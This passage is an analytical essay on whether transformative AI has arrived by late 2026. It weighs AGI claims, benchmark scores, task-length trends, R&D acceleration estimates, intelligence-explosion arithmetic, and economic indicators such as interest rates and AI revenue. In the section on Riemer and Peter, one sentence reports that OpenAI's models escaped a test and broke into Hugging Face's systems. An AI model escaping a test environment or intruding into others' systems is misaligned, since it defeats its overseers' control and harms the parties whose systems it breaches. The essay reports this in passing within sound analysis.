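Ordinary growth figures don't show how capable the best AI has become. During 2026, several people who build or sell AI announced that it had reached human level or that the singularity had begun. Even if all of them are right, AI has not necessarily transformed society. An AGI that stays in a laboratory changes very little outside it, and even if a company sold one tomorrow, hospitals and banks would need time to reorganise around it.

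A loop in which AI improves AI would matter more. Cotra thought that AI good mainly at software might count as transformative if it made AI research much faster, and nearly every takeoff model depends on such a loop. But a loop could run for months inside one company before anyone else felt the effects, so it would be stronger evidence about the near future than about the present.

### Declarations of AGI

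In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim about models that still got simple arithmetic wrong. They judged the models by generality rather than excellence, and counted five kinds: the models could discuss almost any topic, do many sorts of task, handle images and sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and pick up a new task from instructions alone. They compared the models to ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable in 1945 but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expected people to recognise the models as the first AGI decades later. This resembles Shehu's appeal to hindsight, except that anyone could apply their standard immediately.

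Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, has kept to this view. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This definition is coherent, but it makes AGI much less important. If AGI arrived by 2023, it has existed for three years while American productivity has grown at about its usual pace.

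In February 2026, four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics made the stronger claim in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring humans. They base this on how the systems behave. A critic replied that they compare people and language models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, although engineers designed the models and know their operating principles. This is a reasonable objection about the meaning of "intelligence", but it matters less to the question of transformation, because an employer who replaces an accountant with software mostly cares about the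 work it produces.

The technology executives didn't offer a standard. Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was under way, and on 25 July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and placed us in its "foothills". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which collects these remarks, defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That standard is much easier to meet than progress too fast for anyone to foresee, and a programming assistant that helps its maker build the next version might meet it.

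OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back would probably date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), but Brockman did not claim that Astra met this definition. OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

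By November the claims were slightly more modest. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

### Astra's two scores

No test for AGI is generally accepted, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The results are strong but very uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed testing.

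Astra wasn't the best model at everything even when it came out. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. The distinction matters for deciding whether Astra is AGI, but it matters less for the economy, because a company can use two systems as easily as one.

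Brockman emphasized Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles and recorded how many actions a typical successful player needed on each level. People can solve all of the games, but AI could solve almost none in the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

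Then Astra scored 62.7 percent, or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, some of which are:

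| Reasoning effort | Notes only | OpenAI's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's tools, the score barely depends on how much Astra reasons, so most of the gap between the two headline numbers seems to come from what the model can remember. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the test supports. That score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which get the same plain setup. The foundation also thinks a real AGI should manage with notes alone. But the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget what they were thinking between moves.

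Using OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It still declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as AI that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas some jobs have neither.

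Some of OpenAI's other launch figures are less reliable. Fortune found that five numbers in the announcement changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back on the same page, and a rival's FrontierMath score dropped by almost ten points.

### What the critics say is missing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied to Altman and Musk before Astra came out. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that neither had explained what they meant, and checks the claim against several possible meanings. He argues that technology hasn't escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that humans haven't merged with machines. He also says that companies that boasted about replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring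 again, though this is evidence about deployment more than ability. In his view, AI is nowhere near able to do everything the best human experts can do.

To support the last point, he uses ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He and Brundage had agreed that AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, and by his count it could do no more than two. Since then, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores have shown some progress towards learning almost any new video game within hours, and its work on Navier–Stokes has shown some progress towards converting ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Neither task is clearly finished, because ARC's puzzles are much simpler than commercial video games and one proof doesn't show that AI can convert proofs in general. Even if both count, and neither was among his original two, the total would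 be four, half of what the bet requires.

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney judge Altman's claim by the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 account of the singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. They argue that current models can't improve themselves, because their internal weights stay fixed once training ends. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they learned nothing from doing so.

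Fixed weights are a weaker objection than they seem, because Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and a model with fixed weights can still write the code that trains its successor. The loop would then run through a series of frozen models. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection is that people still start each round of training and engineering. They also doubt that anyone can rank human and machine intelligence on one scale, but a loop only requires AI that is good enough at AI research.

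Other objections concern the kind of ability that models have. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He is probably still right, and this counts against AGI in the sense of matching people at everything. It is a weak objection to transformative AI, since a technology can transform the economy without matching people at everything, as the steam engine did. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first. Astra's quick learning of the ARC-AGI-3 games partly meets this objection, but it came only after an enormous amount of training.

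Ben Goertzel, another of those early researchers, had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. This objection looks weakest when applied to AI in general, because a model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced, which addresses a question mathematicians had long failed to settle.

### How long a task can AI finish?

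OpenAI's charter sets its threshold for AGI at most economically valuable work, so whether AI can do long pieces of real work is a better test than a game. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They find that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

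At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little over six more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. But an AI with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace somebody for three days.

The statistics behind the trend are fairly sound. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the growth since models passed 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent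 however one treats the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which for the latest models means anything from 12 to 62 hours.

A bigger problem is that the tasks leave out work that calls for judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but this is harder where the work depends on judgement. METR's November update therefore included tasks of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

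Figures from inside the laboratories suggest much shorter horizons in everyday research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put the horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27-hour figure.

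Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. He uses general test scores to reconstruct a METR-style horizon, which comes to 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's own work (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google's. He thinks the gap is growing.

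The gap between benchmarks and work is probably real, but smaller than 133-fold. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index, not measured. Some of the tasks that researchers gave their agents may also have been impossible for anyone, so the agents' failures could understate what AI can do, just as benchmarks are often said to overstate it.

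### Can AI do Epoch's job?

Epoch AI tried to avoid both problems by testing models on its own staff's work. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In February, one of its senior researchers had tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the marks.

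A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including two new releases. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model can earn 82 percent of the marks without finishing any task to the required standard, because the marks it loses may be for essential parts of the job. If a report has ten things to get right, and a model gets each one right 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right in only about 14 percent of reports. Someone has to check every report. At 98 percent, about 82 percent of reports would be entirely right, so further gains could be worth far more than past ones.

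The two models in Hong's headline are almost tied on Epoch's index of test scores but differ by 17 points at real work, so the index also seems to be a poor guide to usefulness in an office. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Brockman's claim was wrong by the charter definition in September and probably still wrong in November. Epoch is one small organisation and its work is unusual, but language models should do well at desk work of this sort. His claim was correct by the definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used, and had been for about three years.

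### When would the loop feed itself?

AI that can't do a whole job might still help build one that can. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine how far this could go if AI took over all AI research and the number of computer chips stayed the same.

In that case, better software lets the same chips do more research, because the AI researchers run faster or in greater numbers. They improve the software again, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The result depends on how many times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, a number usually written *r*. Progress speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

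Suppose *r* is 1.2. When total research has doubled, the software is 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, so AI does research 2.3 times as fast. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research as before, but at 2.3 times the speed it needs only 87 percent of the time. In general:

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1 − *r*)

| *r* | Each doubling of total research takes | Progress |
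|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | Slows |
| 1 | The same time | Steady |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | Speeds up |
| 2 | Half the time | Explodes |

A small difference in *r* can therefore determine whether self-improvement fizzles out or leads to an intelligence explosion, and nobody knows *r* well. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Critics reply that the data are weak and the models fitted to them are doubtful, and they would prefer direct experiments.

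Two physical limits might hold the loop back even if *r* is high. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing an idea for a better algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around both. A Forethought follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

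All of this assumes that AI does all of the research. While people still do a good part of it, doubling the software's efficiency doesn't double the amount of research. If it adds only 20 percent, then by the same arithmetic *r* would have to be about 3.8, not 1, before progress could speed up without outside help. A laboratory can therefore be getting faster with AI's help and still be far from an explosion.

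### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, according to the report, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

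METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the calculation. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

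METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

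Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago. This and other news reports omitted that METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest. If judgement improves more slowly, the overall speed-up is smaller.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Its public report in August described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. METR's *Review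 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

A doubled pace of research is a large change, and it would make every forecast that assumed the old pace too slow. But a tool that sped up research once and then helped no further would produce the same doubling, so the doubling isn't yet evidence of a self-improvement loop. To show a loop, the speed-up would have to keep growing as the models improved, and METR has only one estimate, from one company, with most of the working redacted.

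### Faster coding and faster progress

Most measures of AI's share in AI research count activity, which doesn't establish how much sooner the next model will arrive. For example, OpenAI's researchers write code faster, run more experiments and use agents all day, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users use $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. An agent that does the coding eight times as fast makes the researcher less than 1.8 times as productive overall. The researcher may well fill the spare time with extra code. If so, the amount of code could rise eightfold while the number of good ideas hardly increased.

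OpenAI accepts much of this. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, it expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. The November figures also fit a useful but erratic assistant. According to Udinmwen, agents handled 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model.

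People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Axios adds that people oversee the computing infrastructure across the industry. Some of this is a matter of authority, which a company could quickly hand over if it trusted the model. But judging ideas and results also takes skill, and the models did this badly in November, when they designed tests that METR didn't want and missed the main findings in Epoch's research. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on this skill, known as research taste.

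Anthropic thinks that Claude could soon automate nearly all of AI research and engineering. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that it describes as working under human supervision. If the supervisor still had to choose the questions, research could go no faster than one person could think of good ones. If the supervisor only had to approve them, the human share of the work would be small enough that what happened next would depend on *r*.

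## Which observations would separate arrival from continuing emergence?

An observation helps to decide between two views only if it is more probable on one of them than on the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability on one view ÷ probability on the other)

Widespread use of AI, however fast it grows, is almost no evidence for arrival over continuing emergence, because everyone in the debate expected it. Suppose a reader thinks the two equally likely, then learns that a quarter of American firms use AI. That much use might have been 99 percent likely if transformative AI has arrived and 95 percent likely if AI is still emerging. The odds of arrival would then rise only from 1 to 1.04, and the reader's confidence in it from 50 to 51 percent.

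If "transformative" is used in Karnofsky's sense, several tests would distinguish the positions, though some need data that nobody has collected yet.

### If AI stopped improving today

Suppose nobody ever improves on today's models, but every organisation with a use for them adopts them within ten years, and this raises output by 10 percent. Growth would be about 1 percentage point a year higher for those ten years and would then return to its old rate, leaving the economy 10 percent larger than it would have been.

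By Cotra's figures, the industrial revolution raised growth from about 0.1 to about 1 percent a year. After eighty years at the higher rate, output was about twice what it would have been at the old rate, and it was still growing. A single gain of 10 percent is far smaller. On these numbers, today's AI isn't transformative, and anyone who says transformative AI has arrived must be counting on later improvements or on something other than output.

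The 10 percent is an assumption, and a fairly generous one. It is more than twice the gain that Aldasoro and colleagues found in European firms, and slightly more than most Americans seem to expect by 2030 from AI that keeps improving. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and found that the median answers fit a scenario in which GDP rises by 8 percent, presumably compared with a world without the new AI.

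Three changes to the assumptions could reverse the verdict.

The gain might be much bigger. To match the doubling, AI that had stopped improving would have to raise output by 100 percent, which is about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years. That probably requires cheap robots, since software alone would leave too much of the economy unchanged.

The extra growth might also last. An additional percentage point of growth a year for eighty years would make output 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is enough to count as transformative. This could happen if the models permanently sped up research. Even if AI stopped improving, scientists could still use a 2026 model to find new drugs and batteries in 2060. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of help would raise growth only temporarily.

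Finally, the industrial revolution might have been smaller than Cotra's figures suggest. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), a paper that models AI's effects on the economy and the climate, assumes that it raised productivity growth between 1760 and 1840 from about 2 percent to 5 percent *per decade*. After eighty years, productivity would be only 26 percent higher than at the old rate. A frozen gain of 26 percent would then be enough to match the industrial revolution, which is much easier to imagine than a doubling. Even the supposed 10 percent would add more growth in one decade than the industrial revolution added in any decade before 1840.

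I find this last reversal the least convincing because it considers only the period up to 1840. Steam's largest contributions to British growth came later, and people rank the industrial revolution with the invention of farming because of what happened after that date. But the reversal does show that the verdict depends on a historical number for which economists' estimates differ widely.

Nobody is going to halt AI development to run this experiment. But some organisations will keep old models for years because of cost or regulation, and economists could compare them with similar organisations that never adopted AI. If the gain in output levelled off at a few percent, today's AI was not enough. The comparison would be biased, since organisations that never upgrade are probably also slow to reorganise, and it would not cover ten years until about 2037. It also couldn't settle Shehu's claim,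 which isn't about output.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for a much larger change, an economic singularity, which he defines as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production, such as labour.

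Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily businesses can replace labour with computers. If it is below 1, businesses still need nearly as many people to work with computers even as computers get cheaper, so labour limits growth. If it is above 1, businesses shift so heavily towards computers as they get cheaper that computers take a growing share of all spending. Eventually the economy consists mostly of information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

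Nordhaus simulated an economy in which the number of workers stays the same, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. The economy looked fairly normal for the first few decades, but growth became explosive after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but their wages still soared because total income was growing so fast.

William Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month and has dropped the others.

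| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but a century or so from the threshold | Strong evidence |
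| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity gains outside computing that official figures on IT miss | Negative | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The economist Robin Hanson had discussed an earlier draft in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, where he counted four of the six predictions as rejected by the data.

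Stanford's researchers added other measures, including electricity generation and real interest rates, for a total of 12. In July 2026 they rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence and none as evidence against. They saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In the June version, they had still rated real interest rates as neutral.

Six out of 12 is weaker evidence than it may sound. The bar for mild evidence is a value that chance alone would produce a fifth of the time, so about 2.4 of the 12 measures should pass it even if nothing has changed. Many of the measures also move together, so they are not 12 separate pieces of evidence. A bigger problem is that the lab compares each measure with its level in 2010 and deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Capital's share of income was already rising when Nordhaus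 wrote, for reasons he couldn't identify. If it had kept rising at that pace, it could have been rated "strong" even without ChatGPT.

The speed of the rise in capital's share would be more informative. Nordhaus projected the share forward at 0.47 points a year, which would bring it to his threshold of 80 percent around 2100. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Capital's share would then rise by almost 4 points a year, about eight times the old trend. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. A rise of half a point a year in capital's share would fit every position in this debate, but a rise of 4 points would be very hard to explain without a takeoff.

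Critics of Nordhaus object that an intelligence explosion would barely show in economic data until after it had happened. This is true of a fast takeoff, so his negative results are evidence against a slow takeoff already in progress but almost no evidence against a future fast one.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If investors expect explosive growth, there might be signs of this expectation before the growth begins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) are the best place to look for them.

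People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. Lenders become scarce in both cases, and borrowers must offer them more. In the simplest version of the theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (how fast money loses value to people as they get richer × expected growth)

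Suppose, for example, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich, and that investors see a 10 percent chance of growth jumping from 2 to 30 percent a year five years from now. If it jumps, people will be 3.4 times as rich in ten years as they would otherwise have been, and a dollar will be worth about 30 percent as much to them. A bond that pays one dollar in ten years is then worth 7 percent less today, which raises its yearly return by about 0.7 points. With a 50 percent chance of the jump, the return rises by about 4.3 points. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add about 1 point.

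When Chow and colleagues first made this argument, in January 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The later paper adds evidence that expected growth does raise real rates, using inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts for 89. They chose bonds over shares because faster growth would raise both companies' profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so share prices could rise or fall.

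Real interest rates are no longer low, which could be the signal. The real return on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put the 30-year figure at about 2.95 percent in September and wrote that investors had not seen a 3 percent return in 25 years.

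The level of the ten-year rate alone suggests that investors put the chance of explosive growth within five years below 50 percent. In the worked example, a belief that the chance is 50 percent adds 4.3 percentage points to the rate, so the rate without AI would have to be about minus 1.4 percent. A much smaller probability would fit the observed rate.

Other causes could also explain the rise. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in ten-year rates since 27 February was in real rates, not expected inflation, but that period also covers the war with Iran. Government borrowing is another possible cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate the causes of the longer rise using estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many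 estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 point since 2020, an increase they call a puzzle. They added up the changes over three-day windows around each kind of news. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the increase, while the natural rate *fell* by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern in bond yields. They looked at 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. If the standard theory is right, the releases made investors expect slightly less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction.

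That would be odd, and economists have proposed several ways to avoid the conclusion:

- AI might enrich mainly people who own shares. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.
- AI might create goods so much better than today's that people would rather have their money later. Nicholas Decker makes this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025).
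- AI might improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and let it borrow more cheaply. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this explanation to Kung and colleagues, and The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents their doubts that falling yields mean lower expected growth.

If any of these effects is large, rates could rise, fall or stay the same during a takeoff. The test then has very little power, because whatever rates did would be about as probable on one view as on another. It might have more power if economists could agree on whether a takeoff would raise or lower rates.

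Companies' spending is easier to interpret. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and forecasts of about double that for 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the Wachters' model, the spending makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. So these firms seem to expect something big, but their spending, like bond prices, is only evidence of expectations and can't show that a transition has already happened.

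### How much money AI earns before a takeoff

In a slow takeoff, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so Christiano has argued that its revenue is already evidence about takeoff speed. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will have less impact before then, but they rarely say how much less. Christiano suggested representing their view as a range of annual revenues from $10 million, roughly the scale of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely.

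That range spans six tenfold steps. Passing $100 billion uses up four of them, so the probability of getting that far is one third on the fast view and practically certain on the slow view. Reaching $100 billion therefore triples the odds of a slow takeoff.

| Yearly revenue passed | Probability on the fast view | Odds for slow multiply by | Belief in fast, if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 40% |
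| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 14% |

These factors are all measured from the start of the range, so someone who had already adjusted at $10 billion should shift the odds by only another factor of 1.5 at $100 billion. Someone who began 90 percent sure of a fast takeoff would still be 75 percent sure.

Christiano guessed that large general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year, so the annual total with OpenAI and other sellers has very probably passed $100 billion.

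Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the whole procedure. He thinks that language models are not an early form of AGI and that AGI will need something importantly different. His belief in a fast takeoff therefore implies nothing about how much language models will earn. He would have to forecast that from other knowledge, and a wrong forecast would no more count against a fast takeoff than a physicist's wrong estimate of tritium's half-life would count against the conservation of energy. Byrnes also thought that the early milestones were too easy to reach to count as evidence. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so it had long been obvious that AI could earn $1 billion.

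Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what happens first. If language models transform the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff was slow, however AGI is eventually built. He concluded that Byrnes must expect the impact of language models to level off before it transforms the world. Byrnes agreed, and said it would perhaps level off at about the impact of the internet or the car. Christiano asked what the limit was, and why AI should be able to reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

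The factor of three depends on the even spread, which Byrnes seems right to say isn't his view. If Christiano's range ran to $100 trillion, as he was willing to allow, the factor would be 2.3. If Byrnes put his ceiling somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, passing $100 billion wouldn't count against his view. But that would only postpone the test, because all the evidence would then come from the last tenfold step.

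Christiano admitted that his method could never produce evidence for a fast takeoff while revenue was growing, and he thought this was unavoidable. Similarly, if one person says that the world will end at midnight and another says that it could end at any time today, each hour that passes uneventfully is evidence for the first prediction over the second. But if AI revenue stalled at $300 billion for several years, a slow takeoff through language models would look much less likely.

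AI revenue is better evidence of whether takeoff is fast or slow than of whether transformative AI has arrived or is still emerging. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as Anthropic's recently did, it would rise from $100 billion to $10 trillion in about three years, by late 2029. If it only doubled each year, it would take until about 2033. But revenue of $10 trillion would be roughly a tenth of world output, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was changing little.

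### Can people still go back?

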